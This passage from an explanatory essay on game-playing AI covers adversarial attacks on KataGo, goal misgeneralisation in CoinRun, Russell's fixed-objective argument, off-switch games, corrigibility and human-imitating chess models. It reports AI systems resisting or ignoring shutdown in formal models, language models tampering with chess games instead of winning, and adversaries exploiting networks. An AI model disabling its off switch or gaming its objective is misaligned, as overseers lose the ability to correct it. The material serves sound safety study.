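| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
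| KataGo May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence left a weakness that a newly trained adversary could find, usually with a fraction of the computation used to train the defender. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each network faced a different adversary.

In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The next attacker used a ring of a slightly different size or shape. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the defender's training on one did not carry over well to the next. The training did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 passes and in 4% at 4,096.

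Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, at 512 passes, without using rings. KataGo would give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions would then prevent it from recapturing. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule applied. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games.

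The developer also suggested why rings are so hard to fix. Like ordinary capturing fights, they can occur in an enormous number of arrangements, but self-play produces many ordinary fights and very few rings. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that only plays equal opponents that judge positions the same way may not explore enough. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has been decisively tested.

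Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On positions from 24 of the adversary's games, the attack had an estimated 24% chance of working against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. This is a real improvement, but the researchers measured it on recorded games. They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, which is the test the earlier defences failed.

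According to KataGo's training site, version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, and the project began moving its self-play to them in August. The site's strongest network is now a transformer. It is still unclear whether the newest networks are vulnerable. The site's ratings are poor evidence because they come from games between KataGo networks, which rarely expose the weakness. The vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to doubt that the weakness is gone, although that network had no special training on rings.

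Chess has a milder version of the problem. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the other side can't break, so the game is a draw. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a fortress that people can recognise at once but that Stockfish rates as winning for the side with more pieces. A commenter explains that every change to Stockfish must be tested in games against itself, and that code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. That rule is sensible for winning games, but it leaves students with a wrong evaluation of a position they may well want to ask about.

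### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers found a much clearer failure of aim in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

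During training, running right and going for the coin had earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skill but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The CoinRun agent did badly on a correct objective, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which scored highly on a badly chosen one.

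The researchers made the distinction exact by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, τ. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many rules. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ).

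They tested this in a small grid world. When they moved the goal and the agent walked to the old location, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. When they moved the starting point and the agent got stuck, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, because someone has to list the possible rewards and say how likely each is.

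Even in CoinRun, the agent's aim was hard to determine. It collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have by accident. Its value network's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level and barely changed when the coin was there. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall, moving away from where those estimates were highest. The policy and the value network had learned different substitutes for the coin. A Go program has both components too, so the question of what "the program" aims at may have more than one answer.

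Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information. These repairs were easier than KataGo's, perhaps because nothing in CoinRun was searching for cases the new training had missed.

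Variety can't always settle what the aim should have been. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Only the designers could say whether they had meant it to seek the colour or the shape.

### Whether a chess program has goals

The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* argues against saying that a chess program has the goal of winning. Once trained, the program gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. It doesn't set traps for weak players, look for more games to win or object when its opponent makes an illegal move. The essay accepts that the program chooses legal moves that optimise for winning, or something close to it. But many different goals would produce the same moves, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in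 the wider world. Training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few.

Some of these points are weak. The CoinRun agent also received no reward during its tests, yet observers could see what it was running towards. A program limited to legal moves can still set traps, as KataGo's adversary did with a search that predicted KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play programs don't do this because they search as if the opponent would play the way they do.

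The central point is sound, though. We can't tell from chess games what a program would do with options that chess doesn't offer. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, provides some of those options. Its agents have to win from favourable positions against Stockfish or KataGo. Besides making moves, they can open files, send requests to other software and restart the game up to six times. Two agents that choose the same moves could use these other options very differently.

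In the discussion below the essay, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, agreed that chess programs are safe but gave a different reason. He or she argued that a chess program does have a goal, but is harmless because it has so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. The essayist replied with a stricter definition, under which a system is goal-oriented only if a simple description of its goal also predicts what it does outside the game. By then the two agreed about how chess programs behave, but still disagreed about how much of a system's behaviour a "goal" has to explain.

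The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023) uses a looser definition, based on Daniel Dennett's work. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Such a system typically seeks out certain states in many situations and returns to them when something gets in the way. By this standard Stockfish aims at winning chess games, and we need not assume that it wants anything outside those games. This definition is more useful for questions about how a program treats its human opponent.

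Dung calls a system misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its designers want it to pursue. A crude chess program that loses to mediocre players is aligned, because it aims to win but lacks the skill. Dung argues that OpenAI's CoastRunners boat was misaligned, since lack of skill is a poor explanation for its failure to race. Taking part in the race was easier than finding the exact circuit that earned the most points. People can race, but they often can't match the boat at finding that circuit. A less capable agent might have missed the circuit and raced as intended.

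The argument is convincing for the boat, but judging difficulty by what people find easy can mislead. Beginners can learn to protect a ring of stones, yet none of them can play the rest of the game like KataGo. By that comparison KataGo would be misaligned too, but its network more likely learned a bad way of counting. Dung's point about less capable agents holds up better. A longer search makes KataGo more capable and also makes it lose fewer games to the adversary, as one would expect of a program that aims at winning but misreads the board.

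## Why a fixed objective works on a board and may fail outside it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that game programs succeed under conditions that seldom hold elsewhere. He calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the route planner in a car all work this way. The approach has worked well for games, but Russell considers it a mistake as a general method.

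### Russell's argument

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues roughly as follows:

1. In the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it.
2. On a simulated board, people can state the objective completely, and the machine can do nothing except make moves.
3. In the world, people can almost never state everything they care about.
4. A machine gives no weight to anything the objective omits. A more capable machine finds more ways to raise its score at the expense of those things, so the result can get worse for people as the machine improves.
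5. A capable enough machine will also protect its objective. It can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.
6. People therefore shouldn't deploy machines with fixed objectives when there is a significant chance that those objectives differ from their own.

The least obvious claim is that more competence can make things worse. Suppose a chess website has a program maximise the number of games its members play. A weak program raises the average from four games a day to five by pairing people of similar strength, which the members like. A better one raises it to seven by sending members late-night messages about their falling ratings. An even better one raises it to nine by detecting when members are about to give up for the evening and giving them an easy win. Each program does better than the last at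 its objective, but after the first improvement, the extra games mainly make members lose sleep.

Russell's example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is social media. The programs that choose what people see there typically maximise clicks or something similar, and he argues that they learn to make people more predictable as well as to suit their existing tastes. The evidence for this is indirect. In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell called his account of the mechanism hypothetical because he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google runs.

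Russell also recalled an online argument with Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. LeCun had written that nobody would be stupid enough to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine. When Russell brought up clicks, LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using them because they were the wrong objective. If Russell's account is accurate, a large company did deploy a wrong objective, then noticed the mistake and changed the objective. Russell thinks the harmful effects have continued under the newer measures.

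### What board games can test

Board games provide strong evidence that a machine can optimise whatever objective people give it. Russell told 80,000 Hours that he could train a program to checkmate its opponent or to lose, and that one trained to lose would become extremely good at it. AlphaZero's training on altered rules of chess is further evidence. Both examples support what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Nothing in the training method would lead a stronger program to question its objective.

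Board games support the claim that people can write a complete objective for a match, because the rules define who wins. The support is weaker if "complete" includes everything people want from a game, since an objective of winning leaves out the careful endgame play that a student needs to see.

Evidence that leaving something out of an objective can do damage comes mostly from simulations other than board games, such as CoastRunners, in which a boat circled in a lagoon. Russell's favourite case is a simulation by Karl Sims, who wanted to evolve creatures that could run and rewarded them for the top speed of their centre of mass. Russell says evolution produced extremely tall trees that reached a very high speed by falling over. In both cases the designers could see at once what had gone wrong. These examples show that people write bad objectives, but they don't show how often a bad objective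 would escape notice in a hospital or a bank.

Board games can't test whether a machine would resist being switched off, because no legal move in chess or Go can prevent a shutdown. AlphaZero's record of millions of games without resistance would be the same whether or not Russell is right about machines with more options, so it isn't evidence for or against his view.

In the 2019 magazine article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell compared switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, a correct instruction that nobody can carry out. The comparison holds only if the machine is as far ahead of people at keeping itself running as AlphaGo is at Go. AlphaGo gained its lead by practising in a simulator that reproduced the rules exactly, and it is an open question how far a machine could get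 without one.

### The case of Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish seems to be a counterexample to Russell. It pursues a fixed objective far better than any person can, and players are glad to use it to check their games. The user enters a position, and Stockfish returns a move and an evaluation. It can't send messages, spend money or lock the computer. Whether or not Stockfish has goals, it could pursue them only by choosing chess moves.

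Russell's article lists a similar reply, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". Stockfish deserves a fuller answer, which Russell gives in *If We Succeed*. He accepts the standard model as a special case, suitable when people can completely and correctly specify what matters "within the machine's scope of action". Chess analysis comes close to meeting that condition. So Russell can agree that Stockfish is a good tool while denying that it would still behave well with a wider choice of actions.

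The objective "win this game" is adequate when a program can only make legal moves. If the program can also edit files on the computer that runs the game, the objective doesn't specify whether it may change the position, replace its opponent or alter the recorded result. In 2025, researchers found that language models told to beat a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

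Limiting a program's possible actions isn't enough to make a fixed objective safe, however. A program that recommends videos can only choose what to show next, but its score depends on what people do afterwards, so it can raise the score by changing the people. Stockfish calculates its evaluation from the position alone, so the user's reaction doesn't affect it. If a website trained an analysis tool to maximise the time people spent looking at the analysis, the tool could display the same kinds of moves and numbers as Stockfish, but training would reward it for making a dull game look dramatic.

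Russell himself thought superhuman programs could be useful tools. In the 2020 interview, he suggested that AlphaGo could show students a map of good and bad places to play, and that a simplified version of its search tree could show why a move fails. He was surprised not to have heard of such a tool, although David Wu had already adapted KataGo for analysing human games. People using such tools still decide which positions to ask about and whether to follow the advice.

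### Leaving the objective uncertain

Russell proposes three principles for machines that have to act outside a game. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already given this idea a mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game.

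An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot. The person knows θ, a quantity that describes what the person wants, while the robot has only a probability for each value θ might take. At every turn both players see the state s of the world and choose actions, a for the person and b for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, r(s, a, b; θ), whereas chess and Go are zero-sum. Because the reward depends on θ, the robot has to work out what the person wants in order to score well.

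In one of the researchers' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, uses the average of the remaining values, 0.75, as its estimate, and makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, about 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign of nearly equal preferences, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person gives up 0.04 on the first two items to teach the robot, and gains 3.2 overall.

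This is the main difference from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals by assuming the person is simply pursuing them as well as possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a small experiment in which people did better at a cooking task with an assistance-game robot than with an ordinary one, and most preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both. People seem to teach without being asked, and only the assistance-game robot made use of that teaching.

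Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard when people make mistakes, and Russell illustrates this with chess. If someone loses a game because of a bad move, a machine that assumes perfect rationality would infer that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this error, the machine needs a realistic model of how people think, including what they overlook. It must also handle preferences that change and people who want different things, both of which Russell regards as open problems.

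### When a robot should let itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to analyze when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

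Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Acting at once has an average value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

If the person can tell which case it is and never makes a mistake, waiting has an average value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The difference of 4.5 is the expected harm that the person prevents. A robot whose only aim is to benefit the person therefore has a reason to wait, even without a separate rule about obedience.

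The result depends on the person having a reason to press the switch. If the robot shut off at random 30% of the time, as in a power cut, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75, and the robot would do better to act at once. A person who knows the value of U switches the robot off when its action would be bad, so the press is evidence that the action was bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

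0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e

This equals 2.5 when e is 4.5/11.5, or about 0.39. Once the person errs more than about 39% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
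|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A constant error rate is a crude assumption, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the person a probability of allowing the action equal to

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, the person wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 18% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.3 in the 70% case, still well above 2.5.

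If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

E[π′(U)] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. Waiting for the person is more worthwhile the more uncertain the robot is and the better the person's judgement, and less worthwhile when the robot's own estimate strongly favours one choice.

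The researchers accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to be switched off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly defines the problem for particular circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Smitha Milli and others in which a robot with a good model of a fallible person's preferences served that person better than one that followed every instruction.

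Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the researchers' simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew when it had more actions to choose from. They concluded that the robot's uncertainty should match what it actually doesn't know.

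### After the robot has learned all it can

A robot in an assistance game keeps learning, so it steadily loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to wait. Yudkowsky and others have based an objection on this, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn from people, it can average over any remaining doubts and act on the result, as a machine with a fixed objective would. If it has learned the wrong thing, it stops deferring to people when they most need to correct it.

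In the example above, suppose the robot has become 99% sure that the action is good, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.75 and waiting is worth about 9.40, so it acts. If the action is actually bad, the person loses 15. If the robot had waited, the average loss would have been 0.75.

The usual reply is that a robot that learns soundly would not become confident about the wrong preferences. If it starts by giving some probability to the person's true preferences and interprets behaviour correctly, more evidence should bring it closer to the truth. By the time it stops deferring, it should rarely need correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person may know facts about the situation that the robot doesn't, so even a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly can have a reason to listen.

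In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) accepts that the mathematics holds if the robot's starting beliefs and reward formula contain no errors, but doubts that designers can achieve this. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the −50 outcome at +54.

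A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person, because it rates both possible outcomes of that action higher than the safe outcome. It also ignores an order to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff across all games by 2.5. Even if every other game brought the maximum of 2, those games would raise the average by only 1.9, so people would be better off without the machine.

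Carey then considers a machine hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else, which gives an average value of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the shutdown order works, it takes that route and the losses return. Carey still prefers safety to depend on one small module that engineers can check, rather than on all of a machine's beliefs about human values.

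This side of the argument seems stronger, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. The reply is right about a machine whose model of people is correct. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and the agent knows everything the person has observed. Few real situations meet both of these conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

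Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also identified a limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Russell also told 80,000 Hours that his three principles don't guarantee safety. The theory treats the program as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine could persuade someone to change its wiring.

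Despite this objection, initial uncertainty still has some value. It gives people a period in which they can correct the machine, which would never have a reason to wait for a fallible person if it started out certain. Nobody can say in advance how long that period will last.

### Building houses without seeing the plan

Most early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a far larger one based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house from blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person can see the blueprint, which is one of more than 10^400 possible blueprints. Both players gain one point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for every mistake.

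The assistant uses a modified version of AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search relies on knowing the rules and what counts as a win. Here, what happens next depends partly on the person, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The researchers therefore added an output to the network that estimates which type of block belongs in each cell of the finished house, and another that predicts the person's next action. The search uses both to estimate where each possible action would lead.

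A common training method without search had failed because most of the assistant's blocks early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. It became slightly more helpful when the researchers rewarded it only for its own work. They warned that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building to do more itself.

In simulation, a model of a human builder needed 245 actions to place and remove blocks when working alone, and 179 with the new assistant, which built 26% of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built only 3% and reduced the builder's actions to 241.

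The researchers then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order of the conditions varied so that practice would not favour any of them, and participants weren't told anything about their assistants. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

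With 16 participants the averages are rough, but the gap between the two AI assistants is large. The result is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals. It doesn't test the off-switch argument, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and remove them, and had no switch to disable. The designers also assumed in advance that the person wanted a house finished with as little effort as possible, so the assistant was uncertain only about which house.

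Someone who enjoys building might prefer to place every block themselves. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when a child needs to learn. An assistant for chess students would likewise have to consider that a student may want a hint rather than the best move. Designers would therefore need a θ that describes what people hope to get from an activity as well as the result they are working towards.

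How well the assistant helped also depended on the simulated person it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. One, trained by AlphaZero's method, completed 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. The assistants trained with this model and with another model that only maximised reward were the worst. A model that only imitated recordings of people was too slow, completing 71% after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. The researchers got their best results with a model that combined imitation with search. This model completed 44% after five minutes and 91% after 20.

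## Programs that predict or imitate human play

Chess researchers have also built models of human players, with far more data than Laidlaw and colleagues had for their simulated builders. By 2020, people were playing more than a million games a day on Lichess, which records every move and both players' ratings. A program can learn from these records which move a person of a given rating would play, instead of which move is best.

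The best move and the move a person is most likely to play often differ. Suppose that in some position 60% of players rated 1100 take a pawn and lose their queen, 30% retreat, and 10% find a winning sacrifice. An engine should choose the sacrifice, but a program that predicts human play should choose the pawn capture, which will be right 60% of the time. No program that names a single move can do better in this position, so an accuracy far below 100% may still be close to the highest possible.

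### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess programs that predict human moves, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each.

The networks resemble AlphaZero's but learn from the moves people played instead of the moves the search preferred. In AlphaZero's training term, −Σ π log p, π now puts all its weight on the person's move, so the term becomes −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to that move. The penalty is 0.69 if the policy gave the move a probability of 50% and 3.0 if it gave 5%, whether or not the move was a blunder.

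Maia chooses its moves without search. Adding ten search passes lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including the last six moves by each side in its input raised accuracy by about 3 points.

The researchers tested Maia on about 500,000 positions from each band. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. For comparison, they tested Stockfish while limiting how far it could look ahead, the usual way to make an engine weak enough for ordinary players. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns the way AlphaZero does, at several stages of its training. The table shows the rating band in which each program predicted human moves best.

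| Program | Best accuracy | Rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on the 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

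Every version of Stockfish, including the weakest, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Limiting Stockfish's search depth makes it lose more often but doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the players' rating. Each Maia was most accurate for players rated near the band it was trained on. But the Maias trained on the 1100 and 1900 bands chose the same move in 65% of positions, so much of human play seems to depend little on rating.

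A program can predict single moves accurately and still not play like a human. Suppose players at some level blunder in one position out of five, but in so many different ways that the sound move is always the most common choice. A program that always plays the most common move matches these players 80% of the time, the highest accuracy possible, but unlike them it never blunders. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, use this averaging out of individual mistakes to explain why the weakest Maias appear to outplay the people they imitate. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities reduces the problem by bringing back some of the blunders.

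For stronger players, the error is in the opposite direction. Jacob and colleagues rate the Maia model trained on the 1900 band hundreds of points below the players it imitates, except in very fast games. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network without search may not reliably reproduce moves that depend on calculation.

### Maia's successors

The original Maia needed a separate network for each rating band. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, from 2024, as a single network that takes both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories, as input. Another program, Allie, processes the whole sequence of moves in a game, somewhat as a language model processes a sentence. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that this makes Allie unsuitable for puzzles, which usually come without the preceding moves.

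Maia-3 is the most accurate published predictor of human chess moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained it on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025 (*Chessformer*, 2026). The network represents a player's rating k as a weighted average of two sets of learned numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5,000. The set for 0 gets a weight of (5,000 − k)/5,000, so for a player rated 1500 it counts for 70% and the other set for 30%. This lets the network handle any rating without dividing players into bands.

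On 884,049 test positions, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves. Allie reached 55.9% with search, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Part of the gain comes from extra information, because Maia-3 and Allie used earlier positions in each game, while Maia-2 and the original Maia did not in this comparison. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model that also used the earlier moves, scored 53.7%.

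Monroe and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games that Leela had played against itself. The new network raised Leela's rating by more than 100 Elo points, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The researchers conclude that strength and human-likeness need not conflict. The result supports this conclusion for the network's design, but they trained separate networks for strength and human-likeness, so it does not show that one program can play the strongest moves and the most human ones at the same time.

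Other researchers model individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that training Maia further on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games. A later method, Maia4All, starts from players with similar habits and needs only about 20 games. Such a model could help a coach find a student's recurring mistakes. Related programs can recognise a player from a set of games, which people who use a second account for privacy may not want. For Go, KataGo has a network that predicts the moves of human players of a given strength and historical period.

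### Positions that are equal only for engines

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) tested how well an engine's evaluation, which assumes play at about the engine's own level, describes games between people. Park took 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within 0.1 pawns of equal and examined 16.1 million times that Lichess players reached them in October 2025.

Park calculated each position's skew, which is White's actual average score minus the score predicted from the players' ratings. In fast games between equally rated players, White scores about 51.5% on average. If White scored 565 points in 1,000 such games from some position, the position's skew would be 0.565 − 0.515, or +0.05.

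The typical skew was about 0.02 in either direction, which is small enough to look like chance. Park therefore split the accounts at random into two groups and measured every position's skew separately in each. If a position's skew was 0.05 above the average for its opening in one group, it was about 0.035 above that average in the other. After a correction for measurement noise, the two groups agreed almost perfectly. Most of the pattern also appeared in June 2026, even in games between accounts absent from the October data.

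In 71 positions, the skew was at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups. Near equality, a skew of 0.05 is equivalent to a rating advantage of about 50 points. Some of these positions come from sharp gambits, such as the Englund Gambit, and others from quiet openings with no visible tactics.

Players' clock times also differed. In the strongly skewed positions, the player on the worse side took about 4.2 seconds on the next move, and the player on the better side took about 2.5. In comparable balanced positions, players took 3.2 seconds.

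One explanation is that these positions are harder for one side to play. Another is that people who choose a line have often studied it, while their opponents have not. Park's data cannot separate the two, though the unusually quick moves on the favoured side fit the second well. He plans an experiment that assigns players to sides at random. Until he has the results, students cannot count on gaining five percentage points just by picking the favoured side.

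Stockfish evaluates fortresses incorrectly, but its evaluations of these 1,661 positions may all be correct. Leela, a separate engine, also rated all but one as close to equal. The evaluations are misleading only when a website or a teacher presents them as forecasts of a game between two people.

### A penalty for moves people would not make

A program can also aim for a good result while staying close to human play. In human-regularised play, it looks for the policy π that maximises

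Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it, as estimated by a network trained on human games. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the program's move probabilities are from the human ones. It is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The constant λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this difference.

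To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero while keeping the total probability at 1. This gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides must be scaled so that they add up to 1. The program starts with the human probability of each move and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's value.

Suppose there are three moves, and the best one is also the rarest.

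| Move | Human probability τ | Value Q | Played at λ = 1 | Played at λ = 0.1 | Played at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.50 | 69% | 52% | 1% |
| Second | 25% | 0.55 | 26% | 31% | 3% |
| Third | 5% | 0.65 | 6% | 17% | 96% |

At λ = 0.1, the program's probability of playing the third move is 0.05 × exp(6.5), divided by the total for all three moves. At λ = 1, the program's play is almost indistinguishable from a person's, and its average value is 0.52, the same as for human play to two decimal places. The average rises to 0.54 at λ = 0.1 and 0.65 at λ = 0.02. People choose the first move 14 times as often as the third, so the third becomes the program's most likely choice only when exp(0.15/λ) exceeds 14, which happens when λ falls below about 0.057. The program never plays a move with a human probability of exactly zero, however good the move is.

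AlphaZero's search already does something close to this. The larger its constant c, the closer the search stays to the policy P instead of following the values. Jacob and colleagues replaced P with policies trained on human games and ran 50 search passes per move. With c at 2, search raised the accuracy of the Maia model trained on the 1900 rating band from 53.2% to 54.3% when predicting moves from that band. With c at 0.5, search lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, search raised the accuracy of a network trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%.

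With some settings, the programs won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and also predicted human moves better. Maia's developers had found that search made its predictions worse, probably because their search strayed too far from the human policy. The improvement in prediction was smallest for weak players, which makes sense if they plan less. The researchers did not test these programs against people, so the results don't show how opponents would experience playing them.

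### Learning to play Diplomacy with people

A chess program can win without playing like a human. This is harder in the board game Diplomacy, because a player needs allies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's army can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk.

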